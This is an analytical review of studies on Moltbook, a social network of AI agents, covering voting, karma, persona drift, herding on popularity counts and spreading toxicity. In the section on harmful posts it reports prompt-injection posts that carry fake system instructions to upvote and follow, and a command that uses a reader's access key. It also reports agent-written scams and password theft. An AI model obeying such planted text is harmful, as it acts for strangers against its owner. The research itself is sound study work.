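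Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) describes how OpenClaw connects an agent to the site. The owner installs a file of instructions, which has the agent add Moltbook to its heartbeat, a timer that wakes the agent at intervals to work through a list of recurring tasks. At each Moltbook check, the agent downloads a second file from the site and follows the steps in it, such as reading the feed and perhaps commenting. The checks were several hours apart at launch and 30 minutes apart from 5 February. Because agents download the steps each time, the site's managers can change what thousands of them do by editing one file.

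The owner also writes files that set the agent's personality and memory, and can tell it what to post at any time. A post on Moltbook may therefore come from a model following its routine, a model carrying out a specific request, or an ordinary script using an agent's account.

Meta announced in March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook for an undisclosed sum (DW, 2026). The deal was expected to close in mid-March (Tech Newsday, *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook*, 2026). The site is still running. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, tracked it until 6 October and counted 184,909 agents that had ever posted or commented, about 12 percent of the 1.5 million accounts the site had reported. The number of agents active in a week peaked near 124,000 at launch and has since fallen more than tenfold, but agents still write about 10,000 posts and several tens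 of thousands of comments a day. Most other studies of Moltbook cover only its first weeks, when the most agents were active and the rules changed most often.

### What attracts upvotes

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days. About 54 percent of the posts and 97.3 percent of the comments had no upvotes. Posts received one downvote for every 163 upvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that downvotes typically make up 10 to 20 percent of votes on Reddit. In the longer record kept by De Marzo and colleagues, downvotes make up 0.31 percent of votes on Moltbook, so an agent there has almost no chance of learning from one.

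A few accounts hold most of the karma. The Gini coefficient measures this inequality, from 0 if every account has the same amount to nearly 1 if a single account has everything. Zerhoudi and colleagues give a coefficient of 0.935 for karma in one part of their paper and 0.966 in another. The median agent has 1 karma, while the average is 29. The account with the most karma has 235,000 but only four posts. No post in the dataset received more than 7,858 upvotes, so votes on those four posts cannot explain the total. The researchers believe that someone assigned the karma from outside.

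They also conclude that votes don't indicate quality, mainly because features of a post hardly predict its upvotes. The correlation between word count and upvotes is 0.063, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. This is weak support, because a long post is not necessarily a good one and a few posts with thousands of upvotes can dominate a correlation. In the same data, only 17 percent of posts with ten words or fewer drew any engagement, compared with 85 percent of those with at least 500 words. Length is therefore a good predictor of whether anyone reacts to a post, but a poor predictor of how many upvotes it gets. To find out whether votes track quality, someone would have to rate a sample of posts for accuracy or usefulness without seeing their scores.

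Comments are no substitute for upvotes as a measure of approval. De Marzo and colleagues removed posts that spam accounts had flooded, which were under 1 percent of posts but held about half of the stored comments. Among the rest, the average number of upvotes grew in proportion to

(number of comments)^0.79.

A post with ten times as many comments therefore had about six times as many upvotes, whereas on Reddit it would have about ten times as many. The researchers ruled out four explanations for the gap: hidden downvotes, the author's standing, the timing of votes and contentious subjects.

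### Philosophy, and the site's own suggestions

*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) reports that philosophical posts and posts about identity drew disproportionate engagement. It covers 4,943 posts with more than 50 comments each, sorted into 98 themes. The table shows ten of the themes.

| Theme | Posts | Average upvotes |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agents working overnight | 17 | 232.6 |
| Consciousness and subjective experience | 27 | 100.9 |
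| Agent API reliability and testing | 19 | 81.1 |
| AI church and robotheism | 38 | 58.7 |
| AI consciousness and self-awareness | 25 | 56.2 |
| Supply chain security and code trust | 113 | 51.4 |
| AI workflow automation and content generation | 50 | 51.4 |
| Long-term memory and context management | 294 | 26.9 |
| AI-human emotional relationships | 51 | 7.1 |
| Autonomous AI agent ethics and governance | 51 | 6.2 |

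Posts about consciousness did well, as did some on software testing and security. Posts on ethics and emotional relationships did badly. Many themes contain so few posts that one popular post could account for a high average. The sample also leaves out posts with many upvotes but few comments. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) offers some independent support. Among 357 science-related posts, those on philosophical questions received about 1.6 times as many upvotes, after allowing for the attention a post had already attracted.

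Agents may write about such subjects because the site suggests them. The instructions that owners install suggested topics for posts, such as something the agent had helped its human with. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) compared 2,833 posts that matched these suggestions with about 89,000 that did not. The matching posts, most of which were about "AI life", averaged 73 upvotes, while the others averaged 18. Both groups averaged almost the same number of comments.

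Votes seem to have rewarded what the designers wanted, but the matching posts may also have appeared earlier, when each post had less competition. One of the suggested phrases, "my human", appeared in 17 percent of posts before the site shut down for 44 hours in early February and in 7 percent afterwards. Comparing posts from the same day would show how much of the advantage came from timing.

### Harmful posts and requests for votes

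*When Agents Talk* also used a language model to check 228,684 posts for harm, and flagged 18.28 percent as toxic, manipulative or malicious. Manipulative posts, which use tactics such as false urgency or appeals to fear, made up 12.9 percent, though the paper warns that this category may be too broad. Toxic posts made up 3.7 percent, and malicious posts, such as scams and attempts to steal passwords, made up 1.5 percent. A security specialist reviewed the malicious posts by hand. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a different method on both posts and comments and classed 27.6 percent as harmful, so the total depends heavily on the classifier.

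Neither study reports whether harmful posts earn more upvotes than harmless ones. The closest evidence concerns the ten accounts that produced the most harmful material in Zerhoudi and colleagues' sample. Together they received 80,291 upvotes and only 218 downvotes. However, the study's published totals imply that these accounts wrote about 276,000 posts and comments, which averages 0.3 upvotes each, compared with about 0.9 across the sample. Their average may be low because they wrote mostly comments, which rarely get upvotes. Their large upvote total seems to come from posting constantly, with almost no downvotes to discourage them.

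Some authors ask for votes directly. Michael Riegler and Sushant Gautam examined 19,802 posts for a report on Moltbook and rated its risk "critical". As Zerhoudi and colleagues summarise it, the report found coordinated bots, widespread hostility to humans, and social engineering, which means tricking a target into acting against its interests. Ning Li cites what is apparently the same report, from the Simula Research Laboratory, as finding that 2.6 percent of content contained prompt injection, which is text written to make an agent that reads it treat it as an instruction. Neither summary gives the share of these posts that sought upvotes.

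*When Agents Talk* describes two campaigns to collect upvotes. On 31 January, two accounts, probably run by one person, published 5,295 posts offering "Karma for Karma", 4,999 of them within one minute. The same accounts also published 1,884 posts that opened with a friendly greeting and contained fake system instructions to upvote and follow. Another author supplied a ready-made command for casting three upvotes with the reader's access key.

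An agent that obeys such a post votes without judging it. If enough agents do so, karma will measure an author's skill at issuing commands. The report does not measure how many agents complied, so the effect on scores is unknown. Platforms for people also face vote-trading, but an agent is more likely than a person to mistake "upvote this now" for an instruction from whoever it works for.

### Whether karma shows trust

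In *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view of karma. In a sample of 3,050 posts, they found a correlation of 0.43 between an author's karma and follower count. They interpret this as agents choosing to follow accounts that have proved reliable.

Zerhoudi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.001 between the same two quantities in their much larger dataset. A few accounts with enormous karma and few followers could bring the correlation close to zero, and the smaller sample may have contained no such accounts. The samples may also cover different kinds of agent, since one consists of agents that wrote a few thousand posts and the other of over 100,000 profiles.

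Even a correlation of 0.43 between karma and followers would not show trust. A popular post brings its author both upvotes and followers, whether or not it is true. Agents may also follow an account because their instructions link upvoting to following. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), which studies agents deployed on Moltbook, gives a routine in which an agent upvotes interesting posts and then follows any agent whose content it has upvoted several times. Agents running that routine would produce a correlation between karma and followers without assessing anyone's reliability. It would be evidence of trust if, for example, agents accepted the same claim more readily from a high-karma account than from an unknown one.

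### Why agents upvote so little

Zerhoudi and colleagues trace the shortage of upvotes to the heartbeat. They compared archived copies of the site's instruction files and found that the general instructions encouraged agents to upvote good posts, but the steps agents carried out at each check did not include upvoting. Around 1 March, the site replaced those steps with a version that included an instruction to "upvote every post or comment you genuinely enjoy".

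Upvoting changed little in the following days. The share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4 to 4.8 percent, while the share of posts with one fell from 62.5 to 60.9 percent. The researchers had only four days of data after the change, and posts from those days had less time to collect votes. Their conclusion that agents ignore advice until it becomes a step in the routine is plausible, but the upvote data give it little support.

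Other changes had larger effects. When the site limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, their average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. The March version also told agents not to post merely because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48 percent. Some of that drop may have been a return to normal, because posting had more than doubled in the week after 25 February. Still, an edit to the instructions can coincide with a visible change across the whole site within days, while any effect of upvotes would be much harder to detect.

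### More posts and less of the persona

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *MoltNet* that agents respond to upvotes. They combined ten public datasets covering 148,335 agents and just over a million posts, from Moltbook's launch to the end of February. For each agent, they found the post with the highest score (upvotes minus downvotes) and compared the agent's behavior before and after it.

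Their measure of activity is

number of posts after the top post / total number of posts.

They read a value above 0.5 as a sign that the agent posted more after its greatest success. The average was about 0.6 among agents with the most karma and fell steadily to about 0.35 among those with a karma of around 5.

The measure counts posts but ignores time. Suppose an agent posts once a day for 30 days and its top post comes on day 12. Eighteen of its 30 posts come afterwards, so the measure is 0.6 even though the agent's posting rate never changed.

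It also gives lower values to agents that post little. If an agent has *n* posts and each is equally likely to be the top one, the expected value is

(*n* − 1) / (2*n*).

This is 0.33 for three posts and 0.45 for ten. The average of 0.35 among agents with little karma is therefore about what chance would produce for agents with three or four posts. Agents with more karma have probably posted more, so incentives aren't needed to explain all of the upward trend.

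Top posts must come unusually early for the average to reach 0.6, which is higher than chance alone would produce. The launch may explain this timing. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the share of posts receiving a comment fell from 90 percent in the week before 5 February to 32 percent in the week after, as the number of posts surged. An agent that joined in the first days probably had its best chance of a popular post right away. It also had longer to build up karma, which would put it among the agents with the most karma.

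To measure drift from the persona, Feng and colleagues used 9,214 agents that had a written self-description and at least three posts. They converted each description and post into a list of numbers, as Krishnan and Evans did for Bluesky posts, and calculated the cosine similarity between an agent's description and each of its posts. Cosine similarity is higher when the two lists point in more similar directions. They then averaged the similarities separately for the posts before and after the top post.

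The average fell from 0.345 before to 0.256 after, and 71 percent of the agents moved away from their descriptions. A fall seemed more common among agents with higher-scoring top posts. Feng and colleagues conclude that rewards draw agents away from their stated identities.

They do not compare this with the change around an ordinary post, although their data show that similarity also falls over time. Among agents active for at least a week, the running average for posts and comments fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. Many agents probably begin by introducing themselves, and an introduction will resemble the author's description more than later posts do. Splitting each agent's history at a randomly chosen post, or at the same date for everyone, would show how much of the fall is unrelated to votes.

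The persona also had little influence to begin with. In another test, the researchers paired posts and comments with the descriptions of randomly chosen agents and set a similarity threshold that 5 percent of these pairs exceeded. Only 5.8 percent of posts exceeded it when paired with the description of the agent that wrote them. By that standard, a typical post was barely more similar to its own agent's description than to another agent's, so "drift from the persona" may overstate what happened afterwards.

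### Token-minting posts

About 57 percent of the posts in *MoltNet* are short commands for creating units of a cryptocurrency-like token invented on Moltbook. On 9 February, accounts published 356,389 of these commands, which made up 96 percent of that day's posts.

These commands could produce both of Feng and colleagues' results without any influence from votes. An agent might join in January, write a popular post about consciousness, and then issue hundreds of minting commands in February. It would have far more posts after its top post than before. Its average similarity to its persona would also fall, because a line of token code resembles almost no agent's persona description.

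Feng and colleagues can identify minting posts exactly because each contains the same pattern of code, and they use this to check a different part of their study. They do not mention removing these posts before measuring activity and drift. Repeating both calculations without the minting posts would be easy and might change the results considerably.

### Comparing later posts with the successful ones

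Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for a more specific effect. If an agent learns from votes, its next posts should resemble its successful posts more and its unsuccessful ones less. Their method works as follows:

1. Put an agent's posts in order of time and divide them into consecutive groups, for example of ten.
2. Within one group, take the three posts with the highest scores and the three with the lowest.
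3. Convert every post into a list of numbers, as in *MoltNet*, and average these lists for the top three, the bottom three, the whole group and the next group.
4. Measure how far the whole group is from the top three, and how far the next group is from the same three. Do the same for the bottom three. Distance here is 1 minus the cosine similarity.
5. Calculate "net progress", which is the increase in distance from the bottom three minus the increase in distance from the top three.

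For example, suppose ten posts are at a distance of 0.20 from both their top three and their bottom three. The next ten posts are at 0.25 from that top three and 0.32 from that bottom three. Net progress is (0.32 − 0.20) − (0.25 − 0.20), or 0.07. The agent has changed subject and moved away from both sets, but less far from the successful posts. A positive value therefore means that the agent has shifted toward the successful posts relative to the unsuccessful ones.

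A single positive value proves little, because any change of subject will bring an agent closer to some of its old posts than to others. The researchers therefore built a permutation baseline by keeping an agent's posts unchanged but randomly shuffling the scores within a group of posts, so a post with 40 upvotes might swap scores with one that had none. Then they chose a new top three and bottom three and recalculated net progress. The shuffled scores carry no information about which posts did well, so any remaining pattern comes from how the agent's subjects happen to change. If votes guide agents, the real values should tend to be higher than the shuffled ones.

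They were not, since both sets of values centred on zero and overlapped almost completely. The researchers got the same result when they compared short sequences of words, a test that should detect a change in style. Agents' posts also moved no closer to posts the agents had commented on than to random posts from the same day.

This baseline handles several problems that affect *MoltNet*. General drift, a surge of minting, or a change in the heartbeat alters the text in the same way regardless of the posts' scores, so none of these should make the real values higher than the shuffled ones.

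The test could still miss a real effect. More than half of all posts on Moltbook have no upvotes, so in many groups the "top" and "bottom" posts may differ by one vote or none. Shuffling nearly equal scores changes little, so in these groups even an agent that responded strongly to a popular post would appear not to respond. Repeating the test only on groups where one post clearly outscored the rest would be more informative. An effect as small as the one Brady and colleagues found among Twitter users might also not be visible when two distributions of thousands of noisy values overlap.

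### Whether both results can be right

The two studies measure different things, so their findings conflict less than their conclusions do. Net progress does not measure how often an agent posts. After a successful post, an agent could post twice as often but keep to the same subjects. Some people on Instagram similarly posted sooner when likes came in faster. An agent can also move away from its persona without moving towards its successful posts. That would be evidence against learning from votes, because an agent that repeats what worked should move towards those posts.

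They also cover different agents. Measuring net progress with groups of ten posts requires at least 20 posts per agent, while the average agent in *MoltNet* wrote seven. In a separate test, Li, Li and Zhou found that agents with more posts changed their subjects less. If only agents with short histories respond to votes, a test that leaves them out will not detect the effect. But averages over two or three posts vary more by chance, so short histories are poorly suited to detecting drift.

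Agents that stop posting also complicate the persona test. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 93 percent of agents with at least five actions had been inactive for more than two days when their 40-day record ended. An agent that stops right after its top post drops out of the test because it has no later posts to compare. The remaining agents may be those whose owners had a reason to keep them running, such as selling something. Ning Li found that the share of promotional content rose from 13 percent in the first two days to 28 percent after the early-February shutdown. If the remaining agents shifted towards advertising, that would look like drift from their original persona.

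The evidence that votes change what Moltbook agents write is weak. Li, Li and Zhou's test, the better designed of the two, found no effect. *MoltNet* found large differences but does not rule out ordinary explanations for them.

### When a person is behind the post

An agent may also change its posts after a popular one because its owner noticed the votes and told it to repeat the success. Ning Li tried to separate prompted posts from routine ones by their timing. An agent that acts only on its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person can prompt it at any moment. Li's measure is the standard deviation of the intervals between an author's posts, divided by their average. Intervals of 3, 4 and 5 hours give 0.2. Two intervals of six minutes and one of nearly 12 hours have the same average but give about 1.4.

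Of 7,807 authors with at least three posts, 27 percent had a value below 0.5, which Li treats as autonomous, and 37 percent had a value above 1, which Li treats as a sign of human influence. The rest were unclear. Li also traced six of the themes that made Moltbook famous, including claims of consciousness and a lobster-themed religion, to their first appearance. Three began with irregular posters, one with an author in the unclear range, and two with authors who had posted too little to classify.

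The shutdown provided a further test, because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand when the site came back after 44 hours. Of the authors who posted in the first six hours after it returned, 88 percent had irregular timing, compared with 37 percent overall. Li takes this to confirm that irregular posters had attentive humans behind them.

The shutdown may have made their timing irregular, though. For example, if an agent posts exactly every four hours except for one 44-hour gap, and has ten intervals in all, the intervals average 8 hours with a standard deviation of 12. The agent therefore scores 1.5 and counts as human-influenced. Unless the calculation leaves out the shutdown, agents that posted both before and after it will tend to look irregular even if nobody prompted them.

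Scripts can also post irregularly. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active accounts still posting near the end of their record and found irregular timing in 99, often with bursts of posts less than a second apart. They attribute the bursts to automation because nobody types that fast. In Li's data, four accounts wrote 32 percent of all comments, nearly all on one day, and Li believes one person ran them with a script. Irregular timing therefore shows that an account departed from a regular heartbeat schedule, but not that a person wrote or requested a particular post.

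It is also unclear how many people are involved. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, however, nearly all of the 106,916 X accounts linked to agent profiles were linked to only one agent. The two counts may both be accurate, because one person can open several X accounts and many registered agents never posted. Shared ownership matters for a study of votes because agents with the same owner are not independent cases. If someone with a hundred agents reacts to a popular post by changing the instructions for all of them, the result will look like a trend across the site.

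### Whether the votes reach the agent

Before the March changes, the heartbeat steps did not include checking for replies to the agent's own posts, and an agent that followed only those steps would probably not have looked up its scores. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 91 percent of authors never commented under any given post of their own. Both *MoltNet* and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* use data from before the March changes.

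Some agents knew about karma. Karma was the second most common theme among the heavily discussed posts in *When Agents Talk*, with 198 posts, many of which criticised the karma system or its leaderboard. An agent can write about karma without knowing its own score, but owners may have told agents to check their scores.

Agents also differ in what they remember. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe the standard routine as keeping no memory between sessions, but *When Agents Talk* mentions a memory file that some owners use to carry information over. An agent with such a file could keep a record of its successes for months, much like the agents that Shao and colleagues tested.

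Votes can also affect what agents read, because the site can rank the feed by score, but not every agent reads a ranked feed. The routine in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* requests the 25 newest posts, so the scores of older posts don't affect what those agents read. The March heartbeat made replying to activity on an agent's own posts the top priority, which gives agents a reason to check how their posts did. Studies of later data could therefore reach a different result from the two done in February.

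### What a randomised experiment could settle

An experimenter could remove most of these uncertainties by assigning votes at random, but nobody appears to have published such an experiment on Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite one on a site for people, where a single added upvote made further upvotes 32 percent more likely. That experiment shows how votes influence other voters, whereas one on Moltbook would need to measure how votes influence what the author posts next.

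Meta could test this directly by adding, say, 20 upvotes to a random half of new posts, in the score that the author's agent can look up. Because the split is random, the two halves should be alike on average in quality, date, owner and interest in tokens. If authors in the boosted half then post more often, or return more often to the subject of the boosted post, the extra votes caused the difference.

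The site would also need to keep the extra votes from changing a post's place in the feed. Otherwise boosted posts would attract more comments, and the agent might be responding to those rather than to the votes. The site could also move a second group of posts up the feed without changing their displayed scores, which would show the effect of attention alone.

Moltbook's records would show which agents requested their scores. If agents that looked up a boosted score behaved as before, that would be good evidence that their models are indifferent to votes under their current instructions. If hardly any agents looked, the result would be better evidence about the heartbeat than about the models.

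Owners would still complicate the experiment because they can see the boosted scores too. Researchers could avoid this by running some of the agents themselves, keeping their instructions fixed during the test, and giving only half of them a memory file. Laboratory tests of popularity counts offer similar control, but they lack an audience of thousands of agents with different owners and aims. An experiment on the site could also add downvotes at random to study the effect of penalties, which ordinary voting on Moltbook almost never produces.

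## How agents react to like counts, group norms and hostile posts

Adding upvotes at random on Moltbook would show how a score affects the agent that receives it, but not why other agents vote as they do or how much an agent picks up from reading its feed. Both can be mistaken for effects of reward. If agents upvote whatever already has upvotes, a high score may reflect early luck. A site can also turn hostile without anyone rewarding hostility, because agents may copy the tone of what they read.

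### Feed size and stated norms

In *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026) simulated Sina Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. The 558 agents had profiles and follower links based on real users, and all ran on the model Qwen-8B. The simulation began with 50 real posts about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. An agent could like a post in its feed, repost it, quote it with a comment, or just read it.

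The researchers varied the size of the feed, showing each agent three posts from accounts it followed plus 4, 7, 15 or 30 recommended ones. They also varied the descriptive norm, a statement in the prompt about what users typically do. One version of the prompt omitted it. Another gave typical reactions as about 80 percent likes, 15 percent reposts and 5 percent quotes, and a third gave them as 90 percent reposts and 10 percent quotes.

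When no norm was stated, the odds that an agent would react to a given post were 73 percent lower in the largest feed than in the smallest, before adjusting for the post's popularity. But agents with longer feeds reacted more in total. The published shares imply at most 1.1 reactions per visit with the smallest feed and at least 1.6 with the largest. A platform could therefore collect more likes by lengthening its feeds, even if the posts were no better.

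The norms mainly changed which reaction agents chose. The table gives the estimated percentage of each type among all reactions with the smallest feed.

| Norm in the prompt | Likes | Reposts | Quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8 | 1.5 | 23.7 |
| Mostly likes | 92.7 | under 1 | under 7 |
| Mostly reposts | 29.3 | 61.7 | 9.0 |

The agents followed the norms but did not match the stated percentages. Larger feeds made them concentrate more on the typical reaction, with reposts reaching 82.6 percent under the repost norm. The norms also affected whether agents reacted at all, although the prompts included no instruction on how often to react. In the smallest feed, the like norm raised the odds of a reaction by about a third, and the repost norm lowered them by 37 percent.

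### Why a default prompt is not neutral

Even without a stated norm, agents liked posts far more often than they reposted them. Peng and colleagues conclude that a default prompt is not a neutral control, because its description of the task implies how agents are expected to behave. The model may also be biased toward certain actions. For example, quoting requires writing a comment, and language models sometimes tend to produce longer outputs.

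The default rate of an action limits how much an experiment can increase it. The like norm raised the share of likes by 18 percentage points, while the repost norm raised the share of reposts by 60. This difference does not establish that agents respond more strongly to repost norms, because likes started near 75 percent and had little room to rise. Similarly, if agents like nearly everything by default, rewarding them for liking will appear to do nothing.

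Peng and colleagues also argue that the agents were not simply obeying the prompt, because a norm's effect depended on feed size and popularity. That is weak evidence, since a model that obeys imperfectly could obey more in some situations than in others. The study used only one model and one topic, and other models may have different defaults.

### Popular posts and the effect of the count

Agents in the Weibo simulation saw how many likes and reshares each post had, and this popularity was the strongest predictor of whether they reacted. With the smallest feed and no stated norm, a one-unit rise on the study's logarithmic popularity scale multiplied the odds of a reaction by about 102. Under the repost norm, popularity mattered even more as feeds grew longer.

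But these counts came from the agents' own earlier reactions, not from the researchers. A post that appealed to Qwen-8B would collect likes early and keep collecting them even if no agent could see the count. The figure of 102 therefore combines the effect of seeing the count with the effect of whatever made the post popular.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, separated the two by showing counts to some agents and hiding them from others. They used 48 newly generated songs, presented as titles and lyrics without sound. Each agent chose four titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. The researchers tested 13 models, and for each one they created 17 separate "worlds":

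- In one world, 1,440 agents saw no recommendation counts.
- In eight worlds of 720 agents each, every agent saw the current counts, with the songs in random order.
- In another eight worlds of the same size, agents saw the counts and a list with the most recommended songs at the top.

The first world shows how much a model likes each song when it judges alone. To measure how far another world departs from this, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

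sum over all songs of *p* × log(*p*/*q*),

where *p* is a song's share of the recommendations in the world with counts and *q* is its share in the world without them. Identical shares give zero. If there were only two songs and an even split became 80 to 20, the divergence would be about 0.19, using natural logarithms.

Showing the counts changed the recommendations of all 13 models, even when the songs were in random order, which is good evidence that the count itself has an effect. The choices of the first 30 agents in a world usually predicted a song's later success better than its appeal in the world without counts did. A few early recommendations could make a song do well in one world and badly in another.

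The herding was weaker in reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without that step diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models when the songs were in random order, and 3.2 times as far when popular songs came first. Models with higher scores on general benchmarks also tended to diverge less, so agents built on newer models may be less easily swayed.

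Hashemi and colleagues compared the agents with people in a 2006 experiment, where participants could see how often others had downloaded unfamiliar songs. With the songs in random order, the agents diverged about nine times as far on average as people did. In 15 of the 16 human groups that saw counts, later choices corrected some of the early distortion, but the agents showed no consistent correction. The comparison is loose because people, unlike the agents, heard the music and chose how many songs to try.

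Agents saw the counts both when they picked titles and when they judged the lyrics, so some of the effect may come from agents never reading unpopular songs. The divergence shrank when agents could pick 12 titles instead of four, which fits this explanation. Counts might matter less for social posts, which are short enough to read in the feed. The counts added a good deal of luck, but songs with more appeal still tended to get more recommendations in every model's worlds.

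### The model behind the account

*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* reports that reactions to an agent's posts also depend on which language model runs the agent. Its largest simulations had 40 agents, with four models running ten each. The personas came from real Moltbook accounts, and the researchers rotated the models between them so that different models played the same persona.

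The researchers measured engagement as comments per post, and the agents could not see comment counts. In the main set of 24 four-model runs, an agent's model explained 31.7 percent of the variance in engagement and its persona explained 5.6 percent. That is, predicting each agent's comments per post from its model's average gives a squared error 31.7 percent smaller than predicting the overall average for every agent. For agents left out of the calculation, predictions from the model were about as accurate as before, but predictions from the persona were less accurate than the overall average.

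OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b got the most comments in 21 of the 24 runs, and Mistral's Magistral-Small got the fewest in 23. Agents running on other models also preferred gpt-oss posts, so a preference for their own model's writing alone doesn't explain the result.

Differences between models explained only 10.2 percent of the variance in simulations with two models and 15.6 percent in those with three. The paper concludes that a model's influence grows as more models are added. Part of the increase may come from which models were included. All 24 main four-model runs included both gpt-oss and Magistral, the two extremes, but only one of the ten possible pairs of the five tested models contains both. In the four-model runs that included Google's Gemma, Gemma usually came last instead.

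### What approval from agents measures

The model seems to matter mainly because it affects how posts are written. A simple classifier identified which of five models had written a text with 92 percent accuracy, based on the wording. GLM-4 often used phrases such as "resonates deeply", while gpt-oss used technical terms such as "audit trail". Knowing the model added almost nothing to predictions of engagement that already accounted for length and wording.

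Post length explained about half of gpt-oss's advantage. In the four-model runs, its agents scored 0.90 standard deviations above the average for their run, and 0.46 after adjusting for length. Longer, more technical posts may be more useful, or they may just give other agents more to respond to. Nobody rated the posts for accuracy or usefulness, so the study does not show which explanation is right.

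The study counted comments, not likes, but its result suggests that neither is a reliable measure of quality when agents are the audience. A platform that removed the accounts with the fewest comments would tend to remove Magistral agents and keep gpt-oss agents, regardless of how accurate their posts were. On Moltbook, where owners choose the model, that choice could also explain some differences in karma.

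A platform could compare each post with the average for the model that wrote it, much as Krishnan and Evans compared each Bluesky post with the average for its account. This would remove the advantage of a popular style, but it would also hide any real difference in quality between models. Blind ratings of the posts would show how much of the difference between models comes from style and how much from quality.

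How a platform distributes posts can also outweigh the appeal of a model's posts. The simulation normally stopped a model's agents from posting once they had written much more than their share. Without this limit, GLM-4 agents wrote 74 to 83 percent of all posts. In one three-model test, they also overtook gpt-oss in total comments, although gpt-oss's posts were more attractive when the limit was in place.

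### Toxic posts and toxic replies

Agents may also become hostile by copying what they read. Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara (2026) studied this in *Harm in AI-Driven Societies*, using data from Chirper.ai, a social network for agents that opened in 2023. From 10.4 million posts and comments by about 75,000 agents, they analysed the roughly 8 million in English. They scored each text with Detoxify, an open-source classifier, and counted the highest-scoring 10 percent as toxic.

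The site does not publish what each agent saw, so the researchers counted an agent as exposed to a post only if it had commented on it. They then calculated two rates for each agent. The induced rate, which they call the Influence-Driven Toxic Response Rate, is

toxic replies to toxic posts / toxic posts the agent replied to.

The spontaneous rate, or Spontaneous Toxic Response Rate, is

toxic replies to non-toxic posts / all the agent's toxic replies.

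For example, suppose an agent replies to 20 toxic posts and 80 non-toxic ones, and five of its replies to each group are toxic. Its induced rate is 5/20, or 0.25, because five of its 20 replies to toxic posts are toxic. Its spontaneous rate is 5/10, or 0.5, because five of its ten toxic replies are to non-toxic posts. This differs from the share of its replies to non-toxic posts that are toxic, which is 5/80, or about 6 percent.

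The two rates had a correlation of −0.814 across agents. Coppolillo and colleagues take this to mean that some agents mostly react to toxicity while others produce it unprompted. But the way the rates are calculated tends to make one fall as the other rises. If the agent in the example wrote 15 toxic replies to toxic posts instead of five, its induced rate would rise to 0.75 and its spontaneous rate would fall to 0.25, even though it treated harmless posts as before. Comparing the toxic share of replies to toxic posts with the toxic share of replies to harmless posts would avoid this problem.

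Agents that had replied to more toxic posts were more likely to have written a toxic reply. The number of toxic posts an agent had replied to was enough to predict whether it had ever written a toxic reply with about 87 percent accuracy, compared with 61 percent for guessing "yes" for every agent. Activity could explain much of this, because more active agents reply to more toxic posts and also have more chances to write a toxic reply. If an agent has a fixed 2 percent chance of being toxic in any reply, the chance that it has been toxic at least once is 18 percent after ten replies and 87 percent after a hundred. Testing whether the total number of replies predicts toxicity just as well would be a useful check.

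Replies to toxic posts were more often toxic than replies to harmless ones, so activity is not the whole explanation. But this does not show that the posts caused the toxicity. Agents chose what to reply to, and an agent with an aggressive persona may seek out hostile posts. Some subjects also provoke hostility in both posts and replies. According to a check with Google's Gemini, about 68 percent of the agents with toxic replies had no explicit instruction to be toxic. That makes their personas a less likely explanation, but the subject or milder traits, such as a taste for arguments, may still have contributed.

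### When the first reply is hostile

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence of cause in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*. They generated 200 pairs of Reddit-style threads with GPT-4o mini. Both threads in a pair started from the same post, but the first agent to reply was told to be hostile in one and constructive in the other. The remaining agents had the same neutral instructions in both threads, and none of them received a reward.

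The hostile opening raised the average toxicity of later agents' messages by 0.27 on Detoxify's scale from 0 to 1 when those agents could read the whole thread, and by 0.17 when they saw only the message they were answering. These averages exclude the first agent's own messages. Many messages stayed mild, but about one in twenty scored above 0.93.

These results show that a hostile message can make other agents hostile without any likes. The effect also appeared with Llama-3.1-8B. In a test where agents also read a running summary of the thread, toxicity rose by 0.13 with that model and by 0.17 with GPT-4o mini. The experiment covers only replies within a single thread, so it does not show whether agents would carry the hostility into unrelated conversations.

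### Changes over a year on Chirper

In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) followed 32,000 Chirper agents and their 7 million posts from April 2023 to May 2024. About 31 percent of the agents wrote at least one toxic post. Of these, four in five received slightly more engagement on their non-toxic posts, so engagement did not reward toxicity for most of them. The remaining fifth received far more engagement on their toxic posts.

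The agents' posts also became less like their personas over time. On Moltbook, Feng and colleagues attributed a similar drift to upvotes. Hashemi and Macy point to social influence instead, because connected agents wrote more similar posts the longer they had been connected. The same was true of about 4,800 agents that never had a persona. But connected agents would also grow more alike if the whole site were converging on the same subjects. Hashemi and Macy call their study descriptive, and it does not establish whether influence or reward caused the drift.

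### A reminder before posting

Hashemi and Macy also tested a simple way to reduce toxic posting, which they call Chain of Social Thought. They add an instruction to the prompt to "consider how your post can affect others emotion" before answering, without retraining the model or adding a penalty. The name refers to chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason in steps before it answers.

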